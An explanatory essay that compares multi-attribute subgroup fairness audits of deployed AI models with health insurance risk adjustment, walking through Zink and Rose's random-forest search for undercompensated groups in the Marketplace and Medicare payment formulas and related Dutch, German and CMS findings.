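# Multi-attribute subgroup audits of deployed AI models and the lesson of health insurance risk adjustment

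## What are risk adjustment and a fairness audit, and why compare them?

Risk adjustment changes payments to health insurers to match the expected cost of the people enrolled. A formula predicts what each person's care will cost, and the regulator moves money from insurers whose members have low predicted costs to those whose members have high ones. A fairness audit checks an AI model that a hospital, employer or other organization already uses on people. The auditor sorts those people into groups and compares how well the model works for each.

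Researchers in both fields usually compare groups on one attribute at a time, such as sex, age band or a diagnosis. In *Identifying undercompensated groups defined by multiple attributes in risk adjustment*, Zink and Rose (2021) instead searched combinations of age, sex and chronic illness for groups whose costs a payment formula underpredicts. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. The same kind of search might find people whom deployed AI models serve badly and ordinary fairness reports miss.

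### Why insurers need a payment formula

Rules that protect sick people create the need for a formula. Van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues (2022) explain in *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* that competition in an unregulated market pushes the premium on each contract toward its expected cost. An insurer that overcharged healthy customers to cover its losses on sick ones would lose the healthy customers to a cheaper rival. So insurers charge sick people more, design separate products for them, or refuse them, leaving many without affordable coverage. Most countries with competitive markets for individual health insurance therefore restrict all of these practices.

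The United States does so in two large markets. One consists of the Marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created, where people without coverage from an employer or a public program can buy insurance. Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 300gg–1* of the U.S. Code, an insurer must accept everyone who applies, though it may limit applications to set enrollment periods and may turn people away in a few cases, such as when a plan's doctors have no capacity left. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 300gg* allows premiums to vary only with family coverage, area, age (by at most 3 to 1 among adults) and tobacco use (by at most 1.5 to 1), so insurers cannot charge people more for being ill.

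The other market is Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover people who qualify for Medicare, the federal program for older and some disabled Americans. Federal regulations in the eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* require each plan to be open to all Medicare beneficiaries in its area at a uniform premium. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a data summary from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that 35.5 million people, or 55 percent of those eligible, were enrolled in February 2026.

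These rules solve one problem but give every insurer a reason to avoid sick people. Suppose two people each pay a premium of $6,000, and one will probably need $2,000 of care while the other will probably need $20,000. Leaving administrative costs aside, the insurer expects to gain $4,000 on the healthy member and lose $14,000 on the sick one. Even an efficient insurer can go bankrupt if it happens to attract many sick members. Risk adjustment is meant to remove the reason to avoid them by giving insurers more money for sick members.

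In the Marketplaces, the money for risk adjustment comes from other insurers. The *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026), from CMS, the federal agency that runs the program, covers 557 insurers in 2025. Insurers whose members had lower-than-average risk paid in, and those whose members had higher-than-average risk received money. The transfers came to about 9 percent of total premiums. *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges*, in the trade publication Becker's Payer Issues, reported that payments to insurers equaled the $11.2 billion in charges.

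In Medicare Advantage, the government pays the plan directly. The payment is a base rate multiplied by the average risk score of the plan's members (MedPAC, 2026). The base rate depends on the plan's bid, which is its estimate of what standard benefits will cost, and on a benchmark that the government sets from local spending in traditional Medicare. The risk score adjusts the payment for members' health.

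### How a risk score works

Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a September presentation to MedPAC, works through the score of a 74-year-old woman. She lives in the community instead of an institution, and she does not receive Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Those facts and her age and sex contribute $4,170 to her predicted annual spending. Diabetes with chronic complications adds $1,753, and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804:

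$4,170 + $1,753 + $4,804 = $10,727

Dividing by $10,558, which stands for average annual spending, turns the dollars into a score:

$10,727 ÷ $10,558 = 1.016

A score of 1.0 means average predicted cost, so this woman's predicted cost is 1.6 percent above average. With a base rate of $1,000 a month, her plan would receive $1,016 a month for her.

The dollar amounts come from a regression, a statistical procedure that relates spending to age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts across many people. For Medicare Advantage, the regression uses data on members of traditional Medicare and relates their spending in one year to their diagnoses from the year before. It finds the dollar amounts that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible.

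The score depends on what a doctor has written down. If nobody had recorded the woman's vascular disease, her predicted spending would drop to $5,923 and her score to 0.561, although her health would be the same. The calculation also adds a separate amount for each disease and nothing for having both, so if the two together cost more than the sum of those amounts, the extra cost goes unpaid.

### Residuals and the people insurers would rather not enroll

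A residual is the difference between what a formula predicts for a person and what is observed. Zink and Rose subtract observed spending from predicted spending, so a negative residual means the plan was paid too little. If the woman in Johnson's example went on to cost her plan $14,000, her residual would be −$3,273.

One person's residual means little, because health spending varies widely from person to person. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Their mean annual spending was $8,345 and their median was $2,421. A close approximation of the official formula missed an individual's spending by $8,359 on average, about as much as the mean. Johnson treats such errors as expected. The payment is still accurate if the errors balance out across a plan's members.

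It is hard to tell from plan-level figures whether they do balance out. After correcting plans' bids for risk scores and geography, Johnson found that the bid at the 90th percentile was still about 40 percent higher than the bid at the 10th. Some of that gap may be error in the formula, but plans also differ in efficiency, administrative costs and profit.

Prediction errors do not cancel out when they are in the same direction for a whole group. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, give the example of people with mental health and substance use disorders whose care costs $10,000 a year on average while the formula predicts $8,000. The shortfall is $2,000 per person, so an insurer with 5,000 such members would be $10 million short each year. Such a group is undercompensated, meaning that its average cost is higher than the payment formula predicts.

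An insurer cannot refuse these people, but it can make its plan unattractive to them. It can set high patient charges for the drugs they take, leave the hospitals with the best reputation for treating their illness out of its network, or direct its advertising at healthier customers. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the insurer only needs to know that it is undercompensated for patients with a certain disease and that these patients care about the quality of a certain treatment. It does not need to know which individuals are expensive. The damage can spread beyond the plan, since a hospital gains little from becoming known for treating patients whom insurers want to avoid.

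A shortfall shows only that an insurer has a motive. For evidence that insurers act on it, Zink and Rose's 2020 paper relies on earlier studies by Shepard, Carey, and Geruso and colleagues, which concern the drugs, services and providers that plans cover. The Medicare Advantage regulations forbid benefits designed to discourage enrollment, but it is hard to prove that a benefit was designed for that purpose. A high charge for a drug, for example, applies to every member, and the insurer may have an ordinary commercial reason for it.

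Errors in the other direction cost the public money. People who cost less than their risk score predicts tend to join Medicare Advantage, a pattern called favorable selection. In a March press release, MedPAC (2026) estimated that this pattern would raise payments to plans by roughly 11 percent in 2026.

### What a fairness audit measures

An AI model can also produce a residual. If a hospital's model gives a patient a 10 percent chance of returning within a month and the patient returns, the prediction was too low. A missed diagnosis is a cruder case, in which the model's output was "no disease" for a patient who had the disease. Some AI errors can't be checked against a recorded truth. If a language model gives different ratings to two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, the auditor can only compare the ratings with each other.

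A missed diagnosis harms the patient directly, whereas an error in a payment formula first affects the insurer and harms the patient only if the insurer responds by making its plan worse.

Auditors summarize a model's results for a group with a few standard measures. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group to whom the model gives the favorable result | A hiring model shortlists 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women: 45% against 30% |
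| False positive rate | Share of people without a condition whom the model flags as having it | A screening model flags 20 of 200 healthy patients: 10% |
| False negative rate | Share of people with a condition whom the model misses | The same model misses 10 of 50 patients with the disease: 20% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 30 fall ill: the prediction is 10 percentage points too low |

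Calibration is the measure most similar to the payment residual, because both compare an average prediction with an average outcome. Unlike the other measures, the selection rate uses only the model's decisions. An auditor can therefore calculate it without knowing who was qualified or ill, but for the same reason a gap in selection rates does not by itself prove an error. Similarly, Zink and Rose point out in their 2020 paper on payments that many undercompensated groups cost more than other people, so a formula that predicted equal spending for everyone would be unfair to them. They also warn that a formula can satisfy one definition of fairness and fail another.

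The study by Reitsma and colleagues is a good example of a single-attribute report, a fairness report that compares groups on one attribute at a time, in this case race and ethnicity. Predicted spending exceeded observed spending by $1,513 a year for Asian or Other Pacific Islander beneficiaries, by $1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries and by $691 for Black beneficiaries. It was below observed spending by $448 for American Indian or Alaska Native beneficiaries and by $129 for non-Hispanic White beneficiaries.

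Those figures don't prove that the formula is generous to most minority groups, because low observed spending partly reflects trouble getting care. A formula that matched observed spending perfectly would perpetuate that disadvantage. Reitsma and colleagues estimated what members of each group would have spent if they used care as comparable White beneficiaries do. For Black beneficiaries, the estimate was $518 a year more than they actually spent. AI audits have the same problem whenever unequal treatment has shaped the recorded outcome.

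### What the comparison has to settle

A report like this one on race and ethnicity gives an average for all Black beneficiaries and, if someone adds sex, an average for all women. It gives no average for Black women with both diabetes and depression. A subgroup is a set of people who share specified values of two or more attributes, and the case for a multi-attribute search depends first on whether some subgroups suffer harm that the separate averages do not show.

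A formula that is right on average for each of two groups may still be wrong for people who belong to both. When analysts fit a formula by ordinary least squares, the prediction errors in the fitting data average exactly zero for every group that has its own yes-or-no term. If diabetes and heart disease each have a term, this holds for each group, but it is not guaranteed for people with both illnesses unless the combination also has a term. Many AI models use other fitting methods and lack even the guarantee for single attributes. Only data can show whether the lack of a guarantee harms anyone.

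An auditor might also be unable to find the subgroup. Zink and Rose had insurance records with diagnoses, ages and actual spending for very large numbers of people. An auditor of a hiring model may have no record of the applicants' illnesses or ethnicity, and may never learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. The auditor also has to decide which combinations of attributes to examine, and Zink and Rose noted in 2020 that defining all the meaningful groups is not always objective.

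Finally, a search through many small subgroups will turn up some that show large errors by chance alone. Ten yes-or-no attributes are enough to sort people into 1,024 profiles, many of them containing few people. An auditor who reports the worst subgroups without a further check will sometimes raise a false alarm, and a company may then try to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

Results in health insurance give reason for both interest and caution. Zink and Rose's search succeeded on the Marketplace formula but not on the Medicare formula.

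## How does the search for undercompensated groups work, and what did it find in the Marketplaces?

### Refitting the payment formula

The search begins with a copy of the Marketplace formula. For each year from 2016 to 2018, Zink and Rose sampled 1 million adults aged 21 to 64 who were insured all year. The records came from MarketScan, a commercial database of claims from employer health plans. These people are not Marketplace members, but federal officials used MarketScan to set the formula's dollar amounts, as McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020) explain in *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*.

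The 2019 version of the formula, which Zink and Rose copied, sorts diagnoses into condition categories and has 94 variables built from them. It already pays insurers extra for patients with certain combinations of illnesses, which officials chose in advance. Each combination includes one of eight illnesses that count as severe. Sepsis with metastatic cancer brings the larger of two extra amounts, and sepsis with end-stage liver disease brings the smaller.

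Zink and Rose refitted the formula by ordinary least squares and added a term for the metropolitan area:

spending = age and sex + condition categories + metropolitan area + error

Insurers can charge higher premiums in expensive areas, so high local prices alone do not leave them undercompensated. Without the area term, they would look undercompensated for an illness that happened to be common in an expensive city.

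The copy differs from the original in ways that affect the dollar figures. Its measure of spending includes the patient's share of the bill, so patients, rather than the insurer, would bear part of any shortfall. It also leaves out the official formula's terms for ten categories of prescription drugs. A refitted copy can still come close to the original. McGuire and colleagues made one that kept the drug terms, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the official ones.

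### Why a least-squares formula still leaves errors

The average residual is zero for every group with its own indicator, or yes-or-no term, because otherwise adjusting that term would reduce the sum of squared errors. Suppose a formula has a term for diabetes, and its predictions for 1,000 people with diabetes are $500 too low on average. Raising the diabetes amount by $500 would reduce the sum by 1,000 × 500², or 250 million, so the original amount did not minimize it.

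The argument does not extend to combinations. In the invented example below, the four groups are the same size, and the formula has one term for diabetes and one for heart disease. Least squares gives a base amount of $1,000, plus $5,000 for diabetes and $6,000 for heart disease.

| Group | Average cost | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither illness | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Diabetes only | $5,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |
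| Heart disease only | $6,000 | $7,000 | +$1,000 |
| Both illnesses | $13,000 | $12,000 | −$1,000 |

The average residual is zero among people with diabetes and among people with heart disease, but the formula falls $1,000 short for people with both. A report that looked at each illness separately would miss this shortfall.

Errors also remain for attributes that the formula omits. Van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2016) studied the Dutch formula in *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (risk equalization is the European name for risk adjustment), using records on 16.5 million people. The average residual was zero for each of 16 groups that the formula defined by hospital diagnosis. But the formula underpaid by €1,231 a year for people who had used home care the year before and by €922 for those who had used physiotherapy, two groups for which it had no indicator.

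The zero is exact only in the data used for the fit, as Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) point out in *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*. In their survey sample of about 380,000 people, average predicted and actual spending differed by €33. American officials also adjust some amounts after the fit, for example so that a severe form of an illness never brings in less money than a milder form.

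Omitted diagnoses are a large part of the problem in the Marketplaces. Zink and Rose defined their twelve chronic conditions with a broader classification than the formula's, so a person can have a mental health disorder in their data while the formula adds no payment for it. McGuire and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the formula's categories captured only 20 percent of the people with mental health disorders under the broader classification. In their own sample of 5 million people, the formula underpaid for all 17 broad disease groups they examined and overpaid by an average of $2,258 for the 14.5 percent of people in none of those groups.

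### Growing the forest and reading off the groups

The next step is to predict the residuals. Zink and Rose gave a random forest five age bands, sex as recorded in the insurance files, and the twelve conditions, which they chose partly because insurers could act on them. A group's description can list each condition as present or absent, or leave it unspecified. With the choices for age and sex, that allows more than nine million descriptions, too many for an analyst to check by hand.

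A forest tries only a small part of them. Each tree starts with people drawn at random from the sample, some more than once and others not at all. The algorithm then picks ten of the attributes at random and splits the people on whichever one leaves the residuals least varied within the two resulting sets. It repeats this in each set with ten newly drawn attributes. Drawing the attributes at random keeps a few strong ones from dominating every tree.

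When the splitting stops, the remaining sets are called terminal nodes, and each one is a candidate group. If a tree splits first on heart disease, then on asthma and then on mental health conditions, one terminal node may contain the people with all three. Another may contain people with heart disease but no asthma. Each person ends up in exactly one terminal node of each tree.

Zink and Rose grew 1,000 trees for each year. They recorded how often each group appeared and its average predicted residual, and kept only groups that appeared in at least 1 percent of the trees in all three years. They ranked the remaining groups by their average residual over the three years. They call this "group importance". It extends ordinary measures of variable importance, which rank single attributes by how much they help a prediction, to combinations of attributes.

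The search used four settings, combining a minimum group size of 100 or 10,000 people with a limit of 8 or 64 terminal nodes per tree. A tree with 8 terminal nodes has only seven splits, so its groups involve few attributes, while a tree with 64 can produce groups with much longer descriptions. The limit on nodes affected the complexity of the groups more than the minimum size did.

Tree searches can miss groups defined by a combination of attributes. In the invented example above, splitting people by diabetes gives two sets that each have an average residual of zero, and so does splitting them by heart disease. Neither split looks useful, so the algorithm may never reach the combination. Statisticians call this a pure interaction, because the attributes matter only together. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024) argues from examples and simulations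 that random forests perform poorly on some pure interactions.

Zink and Rose had an easier task because most of the conditions they studied had a shortfall individually, which the first split could detect. But the blind spot matters for anyone using the method elsewhere, because the groups least visible in single-attribute reports are also the hardest for it to find.

### What the search found

Zink and Rose first calculated the average residual for each condition separately. The table gives these as shortfalls, with the share of the 2018 sample that had each condition. Average spending in the whole sample was between $6,500 and $7,000 a year.

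| Condition | Share of sample, 2018 | Shortfall, 2016 | Shortfall, 2017 | Shortfall, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 4.5% | $5,611 | $6,213 | $5,957 |
| Nervous system conditions | 0.7% | $4,775 | $4,382 | $5,229 |
| Heart disease | 9.3% | $3,924 | $3,813 | $4,903 |
| Kidney disease | 0.6% | $2,838 | $3,126 | $4,596 |
| Asthma and other lung disease | 10.8% | $2,751 | $2,783 | $3,785 |
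| Mental health and substance use | 12.6% | $2,499 | $2,492 | $2,770 |
| Cancer | 6.8% | $2,120 | $2,200 | $2,583 |
| High blood pressure | 13.7% | $1,596 | $1,583 | $1,985 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.6% | $1,963 | $2,593 | $1,760 |
| Viral infections | 0.4% | $419 | $1,508 | $1,276 |
| Lipid disorders | 9.5% | $1,065 | $1,044 | $930 |
| Diabetes | 8.9% | $236 | $188 | $481 |

Most of the shortfalls are between about $1,500 and $5,000. Diabetes, which has its own variable in the formula, has the smallest shortfall in every year.

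The combinations had much larger shortfalls. When groups had to include at least 10,000 people and the tree could have at most 8 terminal nodes, the most undercompensated groups had predicted shortfalls of $10,000 to $29,600 per person. Their members had several chronic conditions, usually a mix of asthma, heart disease, arthritis and mental health or substance use disorders. The overcompensated groups consisted of people without chronic conditions, and the formula overpaid for each group by less than $1,000 per person.

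All four settings gave broadly similar results. When Zink and Rose allowed smaller and more complex groups, cancer, high blood pressure and kidney disease appeared more often in the ten most undercompensated groups. Sex, viral infections and lipid disorders rarely or never helped define a group. The exact combinations varied by year. For instance, nervous system conditions were part of five of the top ten groups in 2016 but none in the later years.

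Under the more complex setting, most of the top overcompensated groups were older people in fairly good health. Averages by age could not have shown this pattern. The refitted formula has terms for age and sex, so its average residual for each age band is zero, and overpayment for healthy people in the older bands therefore balances underpayment for sick ones.

### Asthma, heart disease and mental illness together

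One of the groups had asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder. Zink and Rose estimated its shortfall at up to $12,000 per person, and noted that this was more than the three separate shortfalls added together. In 2018 those came to:

$3,785 + $4,903 + $2,770 = $11,458

The difference is at most $542, or about 5 percent of the combined figure. The sums for 2016 and 2017 were lower, at $9,174 and $9,088. The three-year average is about $9,900, which leaves a difference of up to $2,100. The separate shortfalls account for most of the $12,000 regardless of which years are used.

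Neither difference measures the interaction, because the separate averages overlap. People with both asthma and heart disease count toward the average for each illness. Suppose each of two illnesses always adds $2,000 to the shortfall, and half the people with each illness also have the other. The average shortfall is then $3,000 for each illness. These averages sum to $6,000, although people with both illnesses are only $4,000 short. Such overlap makes the sum too high and can hide an interaction.

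Another error works in the opposite direction, because each separate average is measured from zero instead of from the amount the formula overpays for people with none of the conditions. To obtain the additive effect, an analyst would have to regress the residuals on all three conditions at once and compare the regression's prediction with the group's actual average. Zink and Rose do not report such a regression.

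Zink and Rose's abstract describes the groups with multiple conditions as "previously unidentified". That is true of the combinations, but the table of single conditions already showed which illnesses the formula underpaid. It showed shortfalls for asthma, heart disease and mental illness, and shortfalls above $1,500 in each year for every other condition that they name as common in the top groups.

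The search mainly added groups with larger shortfalls. A regulator might tolerate a shortfall of $2,770 for people with mental health disorders but act on one of $12,000 for those who also have asthma and heart disease. An insurer also has a much stronger reason to avoid the second group.

### Did anyone test the estimates on held-out data?

Zink and Rose compared each group's predicted and observed residuals, but they describe no held-out data. An algorithm that searches for extreme groups tends to pick those whose costs happened to be high in the records it searched, so measuring the shortfall in the same records will make it look somewhat larger than it would be among new people. Repeating the search in three years gives some protection against this, but it does not correct the dollar amounts.

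Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfalls in the largest groups. If we assume that spending within a group has a standard deviation of $30,000, the standard error of the average would be $300 for a group of 10,000 people and $3,000 for a group of 100. A $12,000 shortfall would be far too large to attribute to chance in the larger group. The evidence would be weaker in the smaller group, especially if it was chosen for having the worst shortfall among many candidates.

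The evidence that the formula underpays for single, broad illnesses is stronger because it comes from held-out data. McGuire and colleagues used cross-validation, in which analysts divide the data into parts and predict each part with a formula fitted on the others. They found that payments covered only 81 percent of spending for people with mental health disorders and 91 percent for people with cancer. There is no held-out evidence for the amounts that Zink and Rose attach to combinations.

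### Earlier tree searches in Germany and the Netherlands

German health economists had already used a single regression tree to look for combinations that could improve the payment formula itself. They grew the tree on data from a large social health insurer with nearly 2.9 million members, added the resulting combinations of illnesses to the formula, and fitted it again. On separate evaluation data, the share of variation in spending that the formula explained (R²) rose from 25.43 to 25.81 percent, a gain the researchers called marginal.

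In a doctoral thesis, van Veen (2017) applied the same two steps to the 2014 Dutch formula with stricter checks. The data covered 16.7 million people, almost the whole population, and the formula's variables allowed more than a million combinations. Van Veen used about half the records to grow most of the trees, a quarter to prune them (cut back branches that do not hold up in new data), and the last quarter only to test the extended formulas. Each split also had to pass a significance test that became stricter as the number of possible splits grew.

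Even with so much data, the results varied widely from tree to tree. Van Veen grew five trees, changing the sample, the treatment of extreme costs or the permitted depth each time. Each tree found between 7 and 145 combinations. The first found 128, of which only two to four appeared in each of the other trees, and no combination appeared in all five. Some combinations involved as many as eleven successive splits, which would be hard to explain to an insurer or a doctor.

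Adding the combinations raised R² from 25.56 percent to between 25.64 and 27.34 percent on the held-out records. The best extended formula reduced the average error per person by only €9, from €1,569 to €1,560.

Van Veen also used survey answers from 16,141 people, all in the held-out part of the data, to check groups that the formula's inputs did not identify. For people who had seen a home nurse in the past year, the best extended formula reduced the shortfall from €1,343 to €1,164. The shortfall rose slightly for people in poor general health, from €380 to €391, and for people with limited hearing it rose from €1,207 to €1,232. The journal version of the study, *Exploring the predictive power of interaction terms in a sophisticated risk equalization* (van Veen, van Kleef and colleagues, 2018), concludes that adding interactions may reduce the incentive to avoid some groups and increase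 it for others.

The least-squares property helps to explain why the gains were small. The German and Dutch trees could combine only variables that were already in the formula, and the fit had already brought the average residual for each of those variables to zero, so the trees could find only interactions. Zink and Rose searched a wider set of diagnoses, many of which the formula ignored, so their trees could also find individual illnesses that it underpaid for. Their larger shortfalls are therefore not evidence that interactions matter more in the United States.

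A later Dutch study, *Addressing unanticipated interactions in risk equalization* (Ismail, Stam and colleagues, 2023), replaced the formula with a random forest, trained on 70 percent of a population of 17 million and tested on the rest. R² rose from 32.0 percent with the ordinary formula to 33.5 percent with the forest. The average error was slightly smaller for people whose spending three years earlier had been in the middle 70 percent, but slightly larger for the 15 percent who had spent the most and the 15 percent who had spent the least.

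Analysts can also correct a shortfall without adding a variable, by requiring the formula's payments for a chosen group to match that group's costs. Van Kleef and colleagues did this for Dutch home care users. When they removed the whole shortfall, the formula overpaid by up to €1,280 for some diagnosis groups whose payments had previously matched their costs on average. McGuire and colleagues had a better result with the Marketplace formula. They required accurate payment for cancer, diabetes, heart disease and mental illness, dropped the drug variables, and set aside 1 percent of funds for very expensive patients. Payments moved closer to costs for 15 of the 17 broad disease groups.

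### What regulators check

The regulators described in these studies check groups named in advance, and none is described as running a multi-attribute search. According to McGuire and colleagues, R² was the only measure of accuracy that CMS published for the 2019 Marketplace formula. R² summarizes errors across individuals, so it cannot show which groups the errors affect. An evaluation of an earlier version of the formula compared payments with costs for people grouped by their predicted spending. A 2011 evaluation of the Medicare formula used groups defined by disease, number of earlier hospital stays and demographic characteristics.

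The Dutch regulator's standard check, as Ismail and colleagues describe it, also uses fixed groups. It divides people by their spending three years earlier into the top 15 percent, the middle 70 percent and the bottom 15 percent. The delay filters out one-off expenses, so the remaining errors are more likely to last. But the top group mixes people with very different illnesses, and the formula could underpay for some and overpay for others.

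Regulators respond when researchers point to a particular group, though slowly. The Dutch government knew that its 2015 formula underpaid insurers for users of home care and physiotherapy. It considered adding indicators for both, but the health minister acknowledged that paying insurers more for each user would encourage overuse. Withagen-Koster and colleagues report that by 2016 the formula included past spending on both services. That version still underpaid insurers by about €500 a year for each person who described their health as fair or poor, a group that made up about 24 percent of the population.

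Van Kleef and colleagues call this approach reactive and want regulators to decide beforehand which groups the formula should protect. Ismail and colleagues recommend that regulators use machine learning to look for interactions and then add the useful ones to an ordinary regression, which is easier to explain. They also warn that insurers can run such a search themselves, with newer data and fewer restrictions on the variables, to identify customers to avoid.

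## Why did the same search find no lasting groups in Medicare?

Zink and Rose ran the same kind of search on the Medicare formula and found no group that the formula consistently underpaid or overpaid for over three years. The formula may pay accurately for sick people, or its errors may correlate with attributes that the search did not use.

### What the Medicare search found

For each year from 2016 to 2018, Zink and Rose sampled 1 million people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare. They refitted the 2017 version of the formula with an added term for the county, and left out anyone who had Medicaid in the starting year. The random forest then searched for groups defined by four age bands, sex and chronic conditions. The appendix text mentions only four conditions, but its tables cover the same twelve as the Marketplace search.

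Chronic illness is much more common at these ages. About 46 percent of the Medicare sample had heart disease, compared with 9 percent of the Marketplace sample. Yet the average residual for eleven of the twelve conditions was within $100 of zero every year, while average spending was about $7,500. The exception was chronic viral infections, where the formula underpaid by $358 in 2016 but overpaid by $138 in 2017 and $184 in 2018. For heart disease in 2018, the shortfall was $11 in Medicare and $4,903 in the Marketplaces.

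The combinations were no more stable. The most undercompensated groups had predicted shortfalls of about $500, and the most overcompensated had overpayments of similar size. In 2016, six of the ten most undercompensated groups included people with viral infections, but the formula tended to overpay for such groups over the next two years. Kidney disease appeared in six of the top ten in 2017 but not consistently in other years. When Zink and Rose allowed smaller and more complex groups, very few appeared in more than 1 percent of the trees.

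### Could chance alone produce these groups?

A list that changes every year looks like noise. A rough calculation, which Zink and Rose did not make, supports that reading. In a similar Medicare population, Reitsma and colleagues found that annual spending had a standard deviation of $18,581. The average for a group of 10,000 people therefore has a standard error of about:

$18,581 ÷ √10,000 = $186

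A shortfall of $500 is 2.7 standard errors. For a single group chosen in advance, chance would produce a shortfall that large only about once in 280 tries. But the search reports the worst of many groups. A million people can form 100 separate groups of 10,000, and even if the formula were exactly right for all of them, the worst would appear about $470 short on average. The groups in the forest overlap and vary in size, so the $470 figure is only a guide.

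Some of the groups must also have been smaller than the stated minimum of 10,000, because only 0.4 percent of the sample, or about 4,000 people, had a chronic viral infection. The standard error for a group that size is $294, so even the $358 shortfall in 2016 is unremarkable.

Noise on this scale could not produce the Marketplace shortfalls of $10,000 or more, but it could hide a modest error in Medicare. A lasting shortfall of $200 per member in a group of 10,000 would be about one standard error, so the search could easily miss it. That shortfall would still cost an insurer that covered the whole group $2 million a year.

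### Does predicting next year's costs explain the difference?

The Marketplace formula uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending, while the Medicare formula uses diagnoses from the year before. Zink and Rose followed each formula's timing when they recorded the chronic conditions that defined their groups.

Timing matters because a year of serious illness produces both large bills and many recorded diagnoses. Someone who spends June in the hospital may leave with heart disease, lung disease and depression all newly on record. In same-year data, a long list of conditions is therefore partly a sign that someone happened to need expensive care that year. Many of these people will have recovered by the next year, and their costs will be closer to the prediction. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2021) makes the related point that next-year models put more weight on chronic conditions, while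 same-year models reflect the costs of acute events.

This is a plausible reason for the smaller shortfalls in Medicare, but Zink and Rose did not test it. To do so, they would have had to repeat the Medicare search with same-year diagnoses, or the Marketplace search with diagnoses from the year before.

### Government figures that conflict with the null result

Predicting the next year's spending does not remove every error. CMS used diagnoses from 2014 to predict 2015 spending for the 28 million people in traditional Medicare without kidney failure, then compared the predictions with actual spending. It grouped people by their number of chronic conditions, including many that the formula does not pay for. The table shows the results for people without Medicaid under the 2019 version of the formula.

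| Chronic conditions | People | Actual spending | Predicted spending | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 million | $2,613 | $3,788 | +$1,175 |
| 1–3 | 5.8 million | $4,823 | $5,295 | +$472 |
| 4–6 | 7.8 million | $7,762 | $7,879 | +$117 |
| 7–9 | 4.5 million | $12,995 | $12,520 | −$476 |
| 10 or more | 2.4 million | $24,078 | $22,197 | −$1,881 |

The groups are far too large for chance to explain this pattern. Zink and Rose's exclusion of people with Medicaid does not explain the null result either. Among people with full Medicaid benefits and ten or more conditions, the shortfall was $1,675, slightly smaller than among people without Medicaid.

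CMS's figures contain a combination that a single-attribute report would miss. Across the 100,346 people with HIV, average predicted spending equaled average actual spending. But the formula overpaid by an average of $1,725 for those with one to three chronic conditions and underpaid by an average of $6,262 for the 15,452 with ten or more.

The forest was poorly suited to finding groups of people with many conditions. CMS counted more than a hundred chronic conditions, while Zink and Rose used twelve, so a person with ten conditions on CMS's list might have only a few on theirs. A tree with seven splits also cannot count how many conditions a person has, so it would need a separate branch for each possible combination to pick out everyone with many.

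The results for asthma are harder to reconcile. CMS found a shortfall of $1,282 for people with asthma, which the formula does not pay for. It found no shortfall for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which the formula does pay for. If the two categories do not overlap, the average shortfall across both was about $325. Zink and Rose combined asthma, COPD and other chronic lung diseases into one category, and its average residual was within $13 of zero every year. The category has more than 370,000 people, so the standard error is only about $30.

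Differences in the samples may explain part of the gap. For example, CMS included younger disabled people, and Zink and Rose required a complete year of spending, which would exclude people who died during the year. Still, until someone repeats the search, its result is weak evidence that the Medicare formula is accurate for people with several illnesses.

The formula has also changed since then. A 2016 law required CMS to adjust payments for the number of conditions each person has (MedPAC 2020). CMS (2021) announced that it would finish phasing in a formula with such a count in 2022. The new version only modestly reduced the shortfall for people without Medicaid who had ten or more chronic conditions, from $1,881 to $1,683.

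Other errors depend on attributes that insurance claims do not record, so a search of claims data alone could not define the affected groups. CMS measures frailty by asking people whether they have difficulty with bathing, dressing, eating, walking, using the toilet or getting out of a chair. The formula overpredicts spending for people with no difficulties and underpredicts it for people with any, and the underprediction grows with the number of difficulties. CMS corrects for this only in a few programs and plans for frail people, partly because its survey does not cover other programs and plans.

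### Race was not among the attributes

Reitsma and colleagues grouped people only by race and ethnicity. As in Zink and Rose's sample, their 4.4 million people were all 65 or older, and none had Medicaid. The table shows their 2019 residuals with rough standard errors calculated from the spread of spending in each group.

| Group | People | Average residual | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
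| American Indian or Alaska Native | 16,332 | −$448 | $153 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | 82,367 | +$1,513 | $61 |
| Black | 244,408 | +$691 | $40 |
| Hispanic | 151,163 | +$1,088 | $45 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 3,785,544 | −$129 | $10 |

The shortfall for American Indian or Alaska Native beneficiaries is about as large as the $500 shortfalls in the Medicare search, but it deserves more attention. The group was one of a handful named in advance, so it wasn't selected for being extreme, and the results were largely stable when Reitsma and colleagues repeated the analysis with the years before and after. The overpayments for Asian, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries are 17 to 25 standard errors from zero.

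Comparing groups by race alone, an omitted attribute, therefore showed errors up to three times as large as those in the most extreme combinations of age, sex and illness. Longer combinations of the original attributes would not have made up for leaving out race.

### When spending is a poor measure of need

Three of these groups appear to be overpaid, but only if we treat actual spending as the right amount. Suppose two women have the same illnesses and the formula predicts $8,000 for each. One receives $8,500 of care. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and receives $6,500. The formula seems to pay $1,500 too much for the second woman, but if she received the same care as the first, it would pay $500 too little.

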